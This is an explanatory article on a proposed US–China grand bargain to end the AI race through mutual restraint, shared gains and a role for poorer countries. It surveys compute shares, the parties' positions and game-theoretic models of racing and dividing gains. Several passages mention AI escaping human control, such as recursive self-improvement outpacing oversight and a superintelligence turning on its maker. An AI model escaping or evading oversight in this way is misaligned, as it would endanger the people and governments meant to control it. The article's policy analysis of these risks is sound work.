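# A grand bargain on AI: ending the race between major powers in exchange for shared gains and a place for poorer countries

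## The proposed exchange and its parties

A grand bargain on artificial intelligence (AI) is a proposed settlement in which the states that build the most advanced AI stop racing one another, share the technology's benefits, and give poorer countries a say in the rules and a portion of those benefits. The leading states, currently the United States and China, have not signed such a settlement, and no single text defines one. Its parts appear separately in draft treaties, formal models, scenarios and diplomatic offers.

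The two leading states agree to slow down. Each accepts limits on frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose systems of the day, and lets the other check that it keeps to them. In return, each gets the same restraint from its rival and time to make the technology safe. Both also share some of the money and capability that AI brings, with each other and with the rest of the world. Poorer countries, meaning the World Bank's low- and middle-income countries apart from China, receive a share of those gains and a voice in the rules. In exchange, they accept the same limits, so that nobody can move the forbidden work onto their territory.

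*Agreements Have a Clock* (2026), a paper on how long restraint in AI development can last, describes a version of the bargain in which the United States and China agree in 2029 to avoid a race to superintelligence (AI far more capable than people at nearly all intellectual work). They pause AI development at the level of top human experts in 2035 and resume it in 2040.

### Why the parts come as a package

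In an AI race, each state or company speeds up and accepts more risk for fear that a rival will get ahead. According to *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (2026), the competitors now wish, "or claim to wish", to slow down and spend more on safety, but the others would overtake them if they did. Nobody can test whether a company is sincere about this while it can use the race as an excuse. A government that slows down alone is exposed to foreign progress, but both sides can gain if they slow down together.

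Even mutual restraint may be a poor trade for one side. A freeze today would lock in the American lead, and Simon Goldstein and Peter Salib (2026), in *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, argue that China will not sign a deal that leaves it permanently second. Sharing the gains is one way to improve the terms for China. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) describes a scenario, set in early 2026, in which an American company builds a system that can do almost all remote work. China threatens war if development continues, and the two governments sign a lopsided agreement under which China mostly monitors the United States. China might also get the previous generation of models or a direct share of American growth.

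In bargaining theory, the bargaining range is the set of divisions that every party prefers to having no agreement. A payment can create such a range where restraint alone offers none, but it does not solve the commitment problem, which is the difficulty of trusting a promise that its maker will later have both the power and a reason to break. For example, a LawAI commentary considers a deal in which the US and China promise to share their best models. Either country could secretly build a better model and hand over the inferior one. The usual answer is verification, which lets each party check that the others are keeping the agreement. LawAI proposes a joint US–China laboratory that stays at the frontier, so that neither country has to rely on the other's generosity.

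The argument for including everyone else is also partly practical. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025), a review of treaty proposals, treats benefit sharing as a way to get states far from the frontier to sign. Benefit sharing means giving others access to AI's gains as money, compute, models or skills. In *The Politics of AI Benefit-Sharing*, Wiaterek and Snoeij (2025) distinguish this deliberate distribution from gains that spread through markets. The review also describes a trade penalty, in which an international body would certify states that meet safety standards and certified states would restrict trade in AI products with uncertified ones. "Chips for Peace", a proposal by Cullen O'Keefe that *Sharing the AI Windfall* summarises, relies on rewards. A coalition, probably led by the United States, would adopt safety rules, agree not to spread dangerous capabilities, and share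 benefits that "compensate for the burdens associated with regulation".

*Options and Motivations for International AI Benefit Sharing* (Dennis et al., 2025) lists economic growth in low- and middle-income countries, technological self-determination, and states' geopolitical interests as reasons to share, and describes only the first two as altruistic. A bargain relies on the third. That makes it sturdier than charity in one respect, but it also puts poorer countries at a disadvantage, because what they receive for joining will tend to be worth about as much as their joining is worth to the countries providing it.

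### The starting position in late 2026

The widest gap between the two leading states is in compute, the computing power used to train and run AI, which comes mostly from specialised chips in data centres. Using customs records and domestic production data, the research group Epoch AI estimates in *Geopolitics of AI* that 72% of AI compute since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10% in China, including the chips China makes itself. All other countries together have under a fifth. The American share of new compute rose to 78% in the first half of 2026, according to a report on the same research by 何 (2026), *美國獨佔全球AI算力逾七成 加速拉大與中國差距*. China has a larger share of chips than of compute, about 18%, because many of its chips are less powerful.

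The Chinese total is uncertain. Epoch AI estimates that smugglers brought in the equivalent of 290,000 to 1.6 million H100s (an Nvidia chip used as a common unit) through 2025. Its middle estimate of 660,000 would be roughly a third of China's total compute.

Smuggling is profitable because of export controls, which are government limits on selling technology abroad, in this case mainly advanced chips and the machines that make them. The controls also hold back China's own chip production. Epoch AI expects Huawei, China's main AI chip designer, to produce less than 4% as much compute as Nvidia in 2026, and perhaps 1% by 2028 if it cannot get foreign memory. Epoch AI calculates that even if Huawei smuggled in ten times its domestic supply of high-bandwidth memory that year, its output would reach only about 11% of Nvidia's. The United States is vulnerable too. It hosts 5,427 data centres,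 more than ten times as many as any other country, but a single Taiwanese company, TSMC, fabricates almost every leading AI chip, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026).

The United States leads China in AI models by a matter of months. China's strength is in open-weight models, whose developers publish the trained parameters so that anyone with enough compute can run them. Epoch AI found in May that the most capable open-weight models had trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months since January 2026. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* put the lag in cyber capabilities at six to seven months in October, with GLM-5.3, from the Chinese company Z.ai, as the best open model. These comparisons exclude models that American companies have built but not released, so they probably understate the American lead.

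There are two explanations for how China stays so close with a seventh of the compute. One is efficiency: Brundage and Werner (2025) argue in *America First Meets Safety First* that export controls pushed Chinese researchers to get more out of fewer chips. The other is distillation, or training a model on the outputs of a stronger one. If Chinese progress depends mainly on distilling American models, slowing the American frontier would slow China as well, as the Lowy Institute's *Trump’s Nobel dream could be a global AI safety net* points out. But if it depends mainly on efficiency, the United States would give up its lead by slowing down alone.

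China is plainly ahead in energy. Buchanan and Collins (2025) point out in *The AI Grand Bargain* that it produces more than twice as much electricity as the United States and in some months has installed over 90 gigawatts of clean capacity. They cite an estimate that American AI will need 50 gigawatts of new power by 2028. Brundage and Werner think Beijing could build a data centre of five or ten gigawatts much faster than the United States could if it came to see AI as a matter of the Communist Party's survival, though it would still have to obtain the chips.

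Tech Policy Press' *Trump-Xi Summit in Beijing Should Make Shared AI Risks a Priority* repeats a warning that a cyberattack on Chinese factories could disrupt the world about as much as the COVID pandemic did. China limits its exports of rare earths and other critical minerals, and Wu (2025), in *The Case for a Grand Bargain Between America and China*, suggests that Beijing could ease those limits in exchange for looser American technology controls.

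Countries other than the United States and China play little part in training frontier models. In a chart that Dror Poleg drew from Epoch AI's database in August 2026, those two countries account for nearly all the estimated training compute. The chart covers a selected list of models and gives little information about who uses AI.

### Why some people want a deal soon

AI systems now help build their successors. The Center for American Progress's *The U.S. and China Must Explore Pacing the Frontier* (2026) warns that this could soon lead to recursive self-improvement, in which a model improves itself without human help and development moves too fast for humans to oversee. In July, more than 1,300 employees of AI companies signed a letter asking the US government to back international efforts to pace automated AI development.

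Speed threatens the bargain as well as safety. Restraint is safe for a country only if it could respond before a cheating rival's hidden lead became decisive. *Agreements Have a Clock* argues that as the time to respond shrinks, the parties need more monitoring to deter cheating, until the burden of monitoring exceeds what they will accept. Cooperation can then become impossible before the weaker side has caught up. *The Closing Window* (2026) adds that governments may lose the means of restraint unless they start tracking AI hardware and keep the chip supply chain concentrated. Waiting could therefore put a deal out of reach, which gives even someone who is undecided a reason to prepare, though neither argument shows that a deal is a good idea.

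### What each party wants

The United States wants to keep its lead, and its officials doubt that China would stop. "We can't pause," Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said on 8 September, "because the Chinese won't pause." But later that month the two governments agreed to hold a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", according to *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026). Washington also has a commercial reason to spread AI abroad. Carnegie Endowment (2025) argues that exporting AI infrastructure would bring development benefits to poorer countries and secure large, growing markets for American companies. Such exports would be a form of benefit sharing that doesn't require any country to show restraint.

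China wants chips but does not want a treaty that locks in its inferiority. Tong Zhao, an arms-control expert quoted in *MAD problem*, says Chinese strategists are generally sceptical of agreements with a technologically superior side. In Townhall's *Trump Has the Cards for an AI Deal With China* (2026), a columnist who favours a deal recalls mentioning the slow growth of nuclear coordination between Washington and Moscow to a Chinese counterpart in Beijing, who replied, "That did not end well for the Soviet Union." But the Center for American Progress argues that the Communist Party has a selfish reason to talk, because an uncontrolled AI could threaten its rule and the party probably thinks such a system would come from a hurried American laboratory.

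AI companies are parties in practice, though not legally. Five American companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) held an estimated 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025. The heads of several AI developers called for a slowdown in September 2026, but any developer that slowed alone would lose revenue and competitive position, so each would benefit more from a limit that also binds its competitors.

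Middle powers, the states with some industrial or diplomatic weight but no frontier AI of their own, share the risks of AI but have little influence over them. Many are looking for a place in the AI supply chain that would give them leverage. *AI supply chain country report* (Liu and Turobov, 2026) divides that chain into 137 elements. Companies with headquarters in Switzerland hold nine positions, while Swiss territory hosts only one. Vietnam has the reverse pattern, with one position held by its firms and four foreign-owned ones on its territory. Having a position through either companies or territory does not guarantee that a government controls it, so the position may give the government little leverage.

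The governments of poorer countries see AI as a practical tool for public services and economic growth, according to Sharma and Munga (2026), in *South-South AI Collaboration*. A halt at the frontier might therefore do them little harm at first, provided they could keep using existing systems. Their difficulty is that they have had few chances to shape the rules, as Asia Times observed in July. China has courted them with open-weight models and a new AI cooperation body that has 29 founding signatories. Open-weight models create a conflict within the bargain. They let a poorer country run near-frontier AI without asking anyone's permission, which is also why an agreement to stop dangerous capabilities from spreading would have to restrict the most powerful ones.

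### Other uses of the phrase, and the advocates of a deal

"Grand bargain" has other meanings in the same debates. Buchanan and Collins use it for a deal between the US government and its own technology industry, intended to win the race, in which the state supplies energy, foreign talent and protection from spies, and the companies help bring AI into national security. Wu uses it for a general settlement between the United States and China over trade, Taiwan and the international order, with AI as one topic for a strategic dialogue, alongside nuclear, space and cyber threats.

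In *Trump and Xi Should Tackle a Previously Impossible AI Conversation*, Singer (2026) calls a grand bargain that would bring a broad détente in AI competition "neither realistic nor desirable". Singer also rejects trading chips for safety commitments, and prefers narrow talks on how to test models for extreme risks. CFR's *How Trump Should Approach AI Talks With China* is even more doubtful, and rates China's willingness to make and keep robust safety commitments as low.

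Most of those who want a deal want only one part of it. Jason Hausenloy, an AI safety researcher, calls for a "grand AI deal" in RealClearWire's *The AI Deal of the Century?* (2025), but his deal would ban only superintelligence. The United States and China would go on competing in commercial AI, the threat of cyberattacks on data centres would back up the ban, and the only incentive to agree would be the danger both sides already face. *The Manhattan Trap* (2025) also argues for restraint, because a race to superintelligence would be so harmful that self-interested states should prefer to control it. Sebastian Mallaby of the Council on Foreign Relations would offer China looser export controls in exchange for a safety pact, as Domino Theory's *How Chip Export Controls Might Factor Into the U.S.-China AI Safety Dialogue* reports. One draft agreement, *An International Agreement to Prevent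 the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), would have the United States and China lead a coalition that halts dangerous development and keeps today's safe applications available.

Few texts combine restraint, shared gains and a place for poorer countries. Chips for Peace comes fairly close, but its coalition is American-led and may not include China. LawAI's joint laboratory gives China an equal share, but its only members are China and the United States.

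## Models of when rivals gain by stopping a race

Two rivals can race for different reasons, and the reason determines what a treaty between them has to do. Game theory describes two cases. In a prisoner's dilemma, each side gains by racing whatever the other does, although both would prefer that nobody raced. Here a treaty has to remove a constant temptation to cheat. In a stag hunt, each side would rather hold back if the other does, and races only because it expects the other to race. The treaty then only has to make each side confident enough that the other will hold back.

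### Which game the AI race is

Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025) fit both games into one model in *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*. Two countries race to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can replace human thinking in most or all economic and military tasks. Each chooses either a baseline pace or an accelerated one that takes resources away from reducing risk. The first to reach AGI receives a payoff A, and the other receives B. At equal speeds, each is equally likely to be first, but if only one accelerates, the slower country's chance falls to x. If either accelerates, both countries' payoffs fall by c, which represents dangers such as war, misuse or an AI that nobody controls.

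A country that accelerates alone therefore gains (0.5 − x)(A − B) and loses c. If A is 10, B is 2 and x is 0.25, the gain is 2. The table below shows the payoffs for these values when c is 1, with the row country's payoff first.

| | Rival keeps to baseline | Rival accelerates |
|---|---|---|
| **Baseline** | 6, 6 | 3, 7 |
| **Accelerate** | 7, 3 | 5, 5 |

Accelerating gives a higher payoff in both columns, so both countries accelerate and get 5 when they could have had 6. This is a prisoner's dilemma. With a cost of 3, the game becomes a stag hunt.

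| | Rival keeps to baseline | Rival accelerates |
|---|---|---|
| **Baseline** | 6, 6 | 1, 5 |
| **Accelerate** | 5, 1 | 3, 3 |

Now a country whose rival holds back gets 6 by also holding back and only 5 by accelerating. Mutual restraint is stable, but a mutual race is stable too, because a country that holds back alone gets 1. With these payoffs, a country should hold back only if it thinks the chance that its rival will too is more than two-thirds.

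Which game applies depends on how much better it is to be first than second, how much speed improves the odds, and how much danger haste adds. Sharing the gains makes being first less of an advantage. If the winner in the prisoner's dilemma above had to pass on enough to make the payoffs 7.5 and 4.5, accelerating would gain a country only 0.75, less than the 1 it would lose from the added danger. The two countries would then be in a stag hunt, even if neither had changed its view of the danger. But the model assumes that both countries agree on all these numbers, and that one country's haste creates the full danger. If a second racer added to the danger, one country could reduce it by slowing down alone.

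A blog post, *The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, derives a simpler test by assuming that nothing changes if nobody builds superintelligence. A state that builds alone wins W if the AI is safe and suffers D if it isn't. It prefers not to build when the chance of disaster exceeds W/(W + |D|). That threshold is 50% if disaster is as bad as victory is good, 10% if disaster is nine times as bad, and 1% if it is 99 times as bad. One reader replied that a leader might see it differently, since superintelligence built soon could save them from dying of old age.

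This formula leaves out how bad it would be to lose to the rival, because defeat isn't one of the outcomes a state weighs when deciding whether to break a mutual pause. But how bad defeat would be does affect how much trust the pause requires. If disaster has a 20% chance and is nine times as bad as victory is good, and defeat is only as bad as victory is good, the post's payoffs imply that a state should pause when it thinks its rival is more than 44% likely to pause. If defeat is five times as bad, the threshold rises to 71%.

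Countries also choose their pace repeatedly, so each can threaten to race tomorrow if the other races today. But AGI would end the game, so the threat deters less as AGI gets closer. Abraham and colleagues consider countries that each keep one pace and earn interim returns until AGI arrives. With the payoffs of the prisoner's dilemma above and a 10% chance of AGI in each round, mutual restraint is stable if it earns a country at least 0.11 more per round than cheating would. With a 50% chance, it must earn at least 1 more per round.

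Root (2026), in *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, models a race in which the United States and China do best together by cooperating but end up sabotaging each other. Repeated play, sudden "wonder weapons" and the option of a preemptive strike all make matters worse. Conditions for cooperation could appear once Root adds risks that accumulate over time, such as misuse and proliferation.

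### How racers trade away safety

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models several teams competing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability drawn at random between 0 and µ, and chooses a safety level between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). A team's score is its capability minus its safety level, and the highest score wins. The winner's safety level is the probability that its AI works, and if the AI fails there is a disaster. Each team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e is the enmity between teams. When e is 1, a team considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

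In the simplest case, no team knows any team's capability, including its own. A team that lowers its safety s by a tiny amount ε raises its chance of winning by ε/µ, and each extra win is worth s × e. But it also adds ε to the danger in the cases where it would have won anyway, which are one in n for n teams. The two effects balance at s = µ/(en). Safety therefore falls as the number of teams n and their enmity e rise, and increases with µ, because a larger µ makes skill matter more relative to lowering safety.

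The paper's formulas give these chances of disaster when µ is 1:

| What teams know | 2 teams, enmity 1 | 5 teams, enmity 1 | 2 teams, enmity 0.5 | 5 teams, enmity 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 50% | 80% | 0% | 60% |
| Only their own | 67% | 83% | 56% | 72% |
| Everyone's | 67% | 83% | 42% | 67% |

More teams mean more danger in every case in the table. The model has one exception, when teams know only their own capability and µ is large, because only weak teams then take risks and a weak team is unlikely to beat many others. Lower enmity always reduces the danger, and it is what a bargain can change most directly, since promising the loser part of the gains makes a rival's success less bad. Armstrong and colleagues also suggest merging teams into joint projects, which would reduce enmity and the number of competing teams.

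Surprisingly, Armstrong and colleagues find that the danger rises when teams know how far along their rivals are. A team that knows it is just ahead of a close rival has more reason to cut corners on safety than a team that doesn't know where it stands. This complicates any plan to make AI development more transparent before an agreement is in place, although Armstrong and colleagues recognise that secrecy can also prevent the trust an agreement needs. The model can't show whether states would stop, because every team in it has to build AI.

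### When a moratorium serves each country

*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) models two states that can each race to build superintelligence or pause work on it. A state that races and wins runs a 15% risk of catastrophe, while a state that pauses runs no such risk but is less likely to win. A safe victory is worth 1 and a safe defeat 1 − W, where W is the winner's advantage. Both states lose C in a catastrophe. The other variables are the gap in capability between the two states and σ, the uncertainty about what it takes to build superintelligence.

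The 15% figure is a judgment based on surveys. Between 38% and 51% of more than 2,700 AI researchers saw at least a 10% chance of outcomes as bad as a permanent loss of human control.

Let r be the rival's chance of winning when both sides make the same choice, and let k be 0.15/σ. A state will join a rival's pause if

C > (W/0.15)(1 − e^(−k)) r − 1,

and it will pause even while its rival races if

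C > (0.85W/0.15)(e^k − 1) r − 1.

For two equally capable states, the thresholds are:

| Assumptions | A mutual pause can hold if C exceeds | Each state pauses regardless if C exceeds |
|---|---|---|
| Winner takes all (W = 1), σ = 0.1 | 1.6 | 8.9 |
| Winner takes all, more uncertainty (σ = 0.2) | 0.8 | 2.2 |
| Smaller winner's advantage (W = 0.7), σ = 0.1 | 0.8 | 5.9 |

In the first row, a catastrophe must be at least 1.6 times as bad as victory is good for a moratorium to benefit both states. Below that ratio they race, which the paper calls Preemption. Between 1.6 and 8.9 they are in a stag hunt, which it calls Trust. Above 8.9 neither wants to race. A pause is easier to reach if winning brings a smaller advantage or if there is more doubt about whether superintelligence is possible.

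A pause is harder to agree on when one state is ahead, because the state that is behind has less to lose by taking risks. Suppose the leader would win 73% of the time at equal speeds. On the first row's assumptions, the leader would join a pause once C passed 0.4, but the laggard would hold out until C passed 2.8. If the leader would win 88% of the time, then for C between about 1.4 and 3.6 the leader pauses on its own and the laggard races to overtake it. So if the United States is well ahead, China is harder to persuade in this model.

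In the model's "moratorium", one state still wins after both pause, but it does so safely. The laggard therefore accepts a probable defeat without the risk of catastrophe, which is a poor offer if the winner takes everything. Sharing the gains lowers W and so improves the offer.

Roussel and colleagues list several things that could undermine their result. More than two competitors would probably leave less room for a pause. States might disagree about the cost of a catastrophe, or keep developing after a rival has won. Leaders also pursue domestic goals, such as winning the next election, that can conflict with the national interest. Roussel and colleagues argue that governments are coming to see the cost of a catastrophe as higher, citing open letters, opinion polls, the Bletchley Declaration that 28 countries signed in 2023, and new national safety institutes. This evidence shows growing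 concern, but it doesn't show that any government puts the cost of a catastrophe at 1.6 times the value of winning. Two of the paper's authors are affiliated with the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a prohibition.

### Why a shared disaster may not deter

Tan (2025), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, reaches nearly the opposite conclusion about how the size of the disaster affects the race. Two states are close to deploying AGI. Its value is V, deploying it costs I, and it is safe with probability π. If it isn't safe, both states lose D. The state that comes second gets a share S of the prize. The payoffs are

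leader: (1 − S)πV − (1 − π)D − I
follower: SπV − (1 − π)D.

The expected harm from disaster, (1 − π)D, appears in both lines, so it cancels out when a state compares leading with following. The state deploys as soon as V exceeds I/((1 − 2S)π), however large D is.

Suppose I is 1, π is 0.8, D is 20 and the follower gets nothing. A state will deploy once the prize is worth 1.25, but it should expect an overall loss if the prize is worth less than 6.25. Tan calls the range between these two values the "suicide region". It grows as the disaster gets worse, because the prize must then be larger to avoid an expected loss, while states still deploy at 1.25.

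The danger can speed up the race if each state thinks it is more careful than its rival. A state that puts its own chance of building a safe AGI at 0.8 and its rival's at 0.7 gains an extra 0.1 × D from going first, where D is the loss it would suffer in a disaster. The states that fear disaster most therefore have the strongest reason to hurry.

The stag hunt leads to a different conclusion from Tan's model because both states can hold back and avoid the disaster. In Tan's model, if one state waits, its rival deploys anyway and the risk of disaster is the same. Fear of a shared disaster therefore restrains a state only if it believes that holding back will help get its rival to do the same.

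Verification can support that belief while both states are far from AGI, since a state that can see its rival is years away has time to be careful. Tan warns that when AGI is close, the same information could lead the state that is behind to deploy an unsafe system because it knows it is about to lose. Tan proposes sharing the prize. With the numbers above, guaranteeing the loser 44% would delay deployment until it benefited the two states together, and an equal split would remove the motive to go first. This assumes that the winner would hand over the loser's share, which is itself a commitment problem.

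### What racing costs the racers

*The Manhattan Trap* argues that the assumptions behind the case for racing are reasons not to race. Those who want to race believe that the first state to build superintelligence will gain a decisive military advantage, and that governments understand this and put survival first. If so, a rival would see an American project as a threat to its existence and might attack the data centres before the work was finished. Protecting the work from spies would stop the rival from keeping up by theft, but it would also give the rival more reason to attack.

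The same assumptions make an accident worse, because an AI strong enough to defeat a superpower's armed forces would be just as dangerous to its maker if it escaped control. The advantage would also have to arrive very quickly to be decisive, which would leave little time to develop ways of controlling the system. And whoever controlled it would have an overwhelming advantage over their fellow citizens, which weakens the argument that a race would defend democracy.

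The paper concludes that the race is a stag hunt and that verification could be "far from perfect". In its illustrative payoffs, mutual restraint is worth 10, a mutual race 1, racing alone 2 and holding back alone 0. A state should then hold back if it thinks there is more than a one-in-nine chance that its rival will too. That threshold is far below the two-thirds in the earlier example, entirely because of how terrible the paper assumes a race would be.

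It also describes a case in which a state would rationally race. In this case, the United States thinks there is a 10% chance of losing control of a superintelligence it builds, and a 20% chance that China will build one if the United States doesn't. If being at China's mercy is as bad as losing control, building is the safer choice. It remains safer despite the risk of disaster, unless an agreement can lower the chance that China builds one.

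The most recent version of the argument comes from Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*. They name three risks that a racing state runs:

- **Being overtaken.** At most one state can win, and it may not be the United States.
- **War.** Automated weapons leave less time to think in a crisis, and governments might hand nuclear decisions to AI. AI power is also harder to count than planes or missiles, so both sides could enter a war expecting to win. A state that feared a rival's sudden breakthrough might strike first, and a dispute over Taiwan, where many of the advanced chips come from, could escalate.
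- **Loss of control.** It is faster to build AGI without making it safe. A race takes time and money from safety research and makes it harder for the rivals to do such research together.

The first two risks are familiar from earlier arms races, but the third is new and threatens the winner as much as the loser. Rendall and colleagues give two reasons the race might not lead to war. Policymakers may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction, and neither country is likely to attack a nuclear power over activity that looks harmless. But Rendall and colleagues think either country might risk an attack if it could see the other's AI improving explosively.

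They also doubt that China is racing to superintelligence, and point out that the United States has repeatedly loosened its own export controls. If the two countries only believe they are in a race, they are in the bad outcome of a stag hunt or heading towards it, and reassurance might help more than concessions. Leonard Dung co-wrote both this paper and the one by Roussel and colleagues, so the agreement between the two papers isn't fully independent.

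### The bargain in numbers

These arguments can be put into one inequality, which shows how much two states would have to divide. Let p be a state's chance of winning a race, and s its share of the gains under a deal. Let d_R be the chance of disaster with a race and d_C the chance without one. The whole prize is worth 1, and both losing and disaster are worth 0. The state prefers the deal if

(1 − d_C) × s > (1 − d_R) × p.

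Suppose a race carries a 20% chance of disaster and a deal 5%, and the stronger state would win the race 70% of the time. Racing is worth 0.8 × 0.7 = 0.56 to it, so it needs at least 0.56/0.95 = 0.589 of the gains from a deal. The weaker state, with a 30% chance of winning, needs 0.253. Together they need 0.842, which leaves 0.158 to divide. Any deal that gives the stronger state between 0.589 and 0.747 makes both better off.

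The amount left over equals (d_R − d_C)/(1 − d_C). It depends on how much danger the deal removes, while the states' relative strength affects only which divisions both would accept. The stronger state would reject an equal split here because it would do better by racing.

Optimism can prevent a deal even if both states agree about the danger. If each believes it has a 70% chance of winning, each demands at least 0.589, and no division satisfies both because the demands add up to 1.179. In this example, a deal is possible only while the two states' estimates of their own chances add up to less than about 1.19. The correct total is 1, so each can overestimate its chance by nine percentage points, but not by ten.

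Mistakes of that size are easy to imagine. American officials can point to their country's lead in compute, and Chinese officials to their lead in electricity and to how closely their models trail American ones. Each side also knows more about its own secret projects than about the other's. Better information about relative strength would help the two sides agree on terms, but in Armstrong and colleagues' model it also makes an unrestrained race more dangerous.

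### Doubts about disaster, victory and cheating

The next table changes the example's assumptions one or two at a time.

| Assumptions | Stronger state needs | Weaker state needs | Left to divide |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original example | 0.589 | 0.253 | 0.158 |
| A race carries only a 6% chance of disaster | 0.693 | 0.297 | 0.011 |
| Disaster is as bad as victory is good (−1) | 0.432 | 0.095 | 0.474 |
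| Both states think they have a 70% chance | 0.589 | 0.589 | none |
| Both think so, but the loser of a race keeps 30% of the prize | 0.488 | 0.488 | 0.023 |
| Each sees a 10% chance that the other will cheat and take everything | 0.655 | 0.281 | 0.064 |

The deal is most sensitive to the danger of racing. If a race is barely more dangerous than a deal, there is almost nothing to gain from stopping, and two states that both see no extra danger have no reason to sign. A deal may still be possible if only one of them sees no extra danger. If that is the stronger state, it demands 0.7 and the weaker state still needs 0.253, which leaves 0.047 to divide. The example also understates the gain from stopping, because it treats disaster as no worse than defeat. If disaster is as bad as victory is good, two states could agree even if each expected to win 70% of the time.

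Nobody can measure these chances, and experts disagree widely about them. A deal depends on what governments believe about them. Rendall and colleagues judge that the Trump administration has shown little concern about whether a superintelligence would have the right goals.

Winning may also be less decisive than the example assumes. *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) argues that the winner might not gain a decisive advantage over the losers. Spies could copy the winner's breakthrough, and the political scientist James Fearon, whom Rendall and colleagues cite, thinks countermeasures could protect nuclear deterrents even against a superintelligence. If the loser of a race keeps part of the prize, the amount left to divide stays the same, but the two states' demands move closer together and optimism does less harm. If the loser keeps 30%, two states that each put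 their chance of winning at 70% can just about reach a deal.

A race with a less decisive victory may also be less dangerous. *The Manhattan Trap* ties the danger to sudden, overwhelming progress. If AI improves gradually and spreads quickly between countries, there is less reason to attack a rival's data centres and more time to fix mistakes, so a deal would prevent less harm. Slow progress therefore weakens the case for a sweeping agreement to stop, as well as the case for racing.

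The risk of cheating reduces the gain from stopping. If each state sees a chance u that the other will secretly keep racing, win and leave it with nothing, the share each needs to accept the deal rises by a factor of 1/(1 − u). In the original example, the deal fails once u passes about 16%. A deal can survive a higher u if the gain from stopping is larger, which is why *The Manhattan Trap* can accept weak verification, since it estimates the harm from a race to be very high.

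Even weak verification carries a security risk. *The Manhattan Trap* draws on work by the political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman, who argue that arms control is rare because inspections thorough enough to catch cheating also expose military secrets. The paper responds that inspectors could monitor a superintelligence project without seeing much else, because its need for the largest data centres would set it apart from ordinary AI. This is less convincing now that companies sell their most capable general-purpose models to businesses and governments. The paper also concedes that control would become harder if developers could spread training across many sites or needed much less compute. Rendall and colleagues expect better algorithms to make superintelligence possible on widely available hardware in the long run. A deal with as small a margin as the one in the example would then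 be hard to keep.

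## Models of how the gains could be divided and the promise kept

In the example of two states with a 70% and a 30% chance of winning, half of AI's gains was worth exactly half as much as all of them. But most people would take a certain half-million dollars over a coin toss for a million, because the first half-million would change their lives more than the second. Economists call this risk aversion. If states are risk-averse about AI's gains, many more deals become possible.

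### A certain share or a gamble on everything

MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025), in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, expect the United States and China to prefer a guaranteed 20% of the power and resources that follow superintelligence to a 20% chance of all of them. Both options average 20%, so the preference comes entirely from risk aversion. One simple model of this values a share at its square root, so that a quarter of the gains is worth half as much as the whole. The guaranteed 20% is then worth about 0.45, while the gamble is worth 0.2, the same as a guaranteed 4%.

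In the example, racing was worth 0.56 to the stronger state, and a deal had a 95% chance of avoiding disaster. The stronger state's share s must now satisfy 0.95 × √s > 0.56, so it needs only 0.347 of the gains. The weaker state needs 0.064. That leaves 0.589, which the two states can keep or give to third countries.

| Assumptions | Stronger state needs | Weaker state needs | Left to divide |
|---|---|---|---|
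| A share is worth its size | 0.589 | 0.253 | 0.158 |
| A share is worth its square root | 0.347 | 0.064 | 0.589 |
| Square root, and both states think they have a 70% chance | 0.347 | 0.347 | 0.305 |
| Square root, and a race is no more dangerous than a deal | 0.490 | 0.090 | 0.420 |
| A share is worth its square | 0.768 | 0.503 | none |

The stronger state would now accept the equal split it rejected before. Optimism is also less of an obstacle to a deal, since two equally confident states can still agree as long as neither puts its own chance of winning above 84%. Both would have a reason to sign even if stopping the race removed no danger, because the deal would insure each of them against defeat.

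These results depend on how states value their share of the gains. The last row describes states that want to dominate, which value half of the gains only a quarter as much as the whole. Two such states would together demand 127% of the gains, so no split can satisfy both, though a deal is still possible if only one state has this preference. Fearon (1995), in *Rationalist Explanations for War*, defined the bargaining range for states that are risk-neutral or risk-averse, and two risk-seeking states may have no such range.

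For ordinary wealth, the square root is a cautious assumption. It implies a relative risk aversion of 0.5, while US federal guidelines cited by MacAskill and Moorhouse put people's at 1.4. But those guidelines are about money, and may not apply to a share of world power. A leader who expects to lose office after anything short of victory might also prefer the gamble, even if the country would not.

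### Deals made before anyone knows who will win

The research group Forethought, which also published MacAskill and Moorhouse's paper, takes the argument further in *Should We Lock in Post-AGI Agreements Under Uncertainty?* (2026). It compares a power-sharing deal to house insurance, which has to be bought before lightning strikes.

In its model, the United States and China each hold 10 units of resources. Without a deal, one of them gains a decisive strategic advantage, meaning enough power to take almost everything, and ends up with 10,000 units while the other falls to 1. Both care about the order of magnitude of what they hold, so going from 10 units to 100 is worth as much as going from 100 to 1,000. At even odds, the gamble is then only as good as a certain 100 units, and an equal split would give each side 5,000. The model's formulas give these results as the odds change:

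| Chance that the US wins | Least the US accepts | Least China accepts | Left to divide |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1% | 1% | 98% |
| 70% | 6.3% | 0.16% | 93.5% |
| 90% | 39.8% | 0.03% | 60.2% |
| 99% | 91.2% | 0.01% | 8.8% |

An equal split suits both sides as long as the American chance is between about 8% and 92%.

Forethought also concludes that both sides should make a deal as early as they can. Suppose the American chance of winning is 80% today, and news will soon move it to either 70% or 90%, with equal likelihood. The amount left to divide is 84% of the total today, but will average only 77% after the news. The average falls from any starting point, because a move toward lopsided odds shrinks the amount by more than an equal move toward even odds increases it. The leading side has some reason to hold out, but the trailing side can offer it a larger share for signing now, and both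 will still do better than if they wait.

These numbers leave more room for a deal than the square-root example because the model assumes stronger risk aversion and a nearly total defeat. Even if the loser kept its present 10 units, each side would still accept about 3% at even odds. The model also assumes that the two governments agree on the odds and that the winner will pay, and the assumption about payment is much harder to defend.

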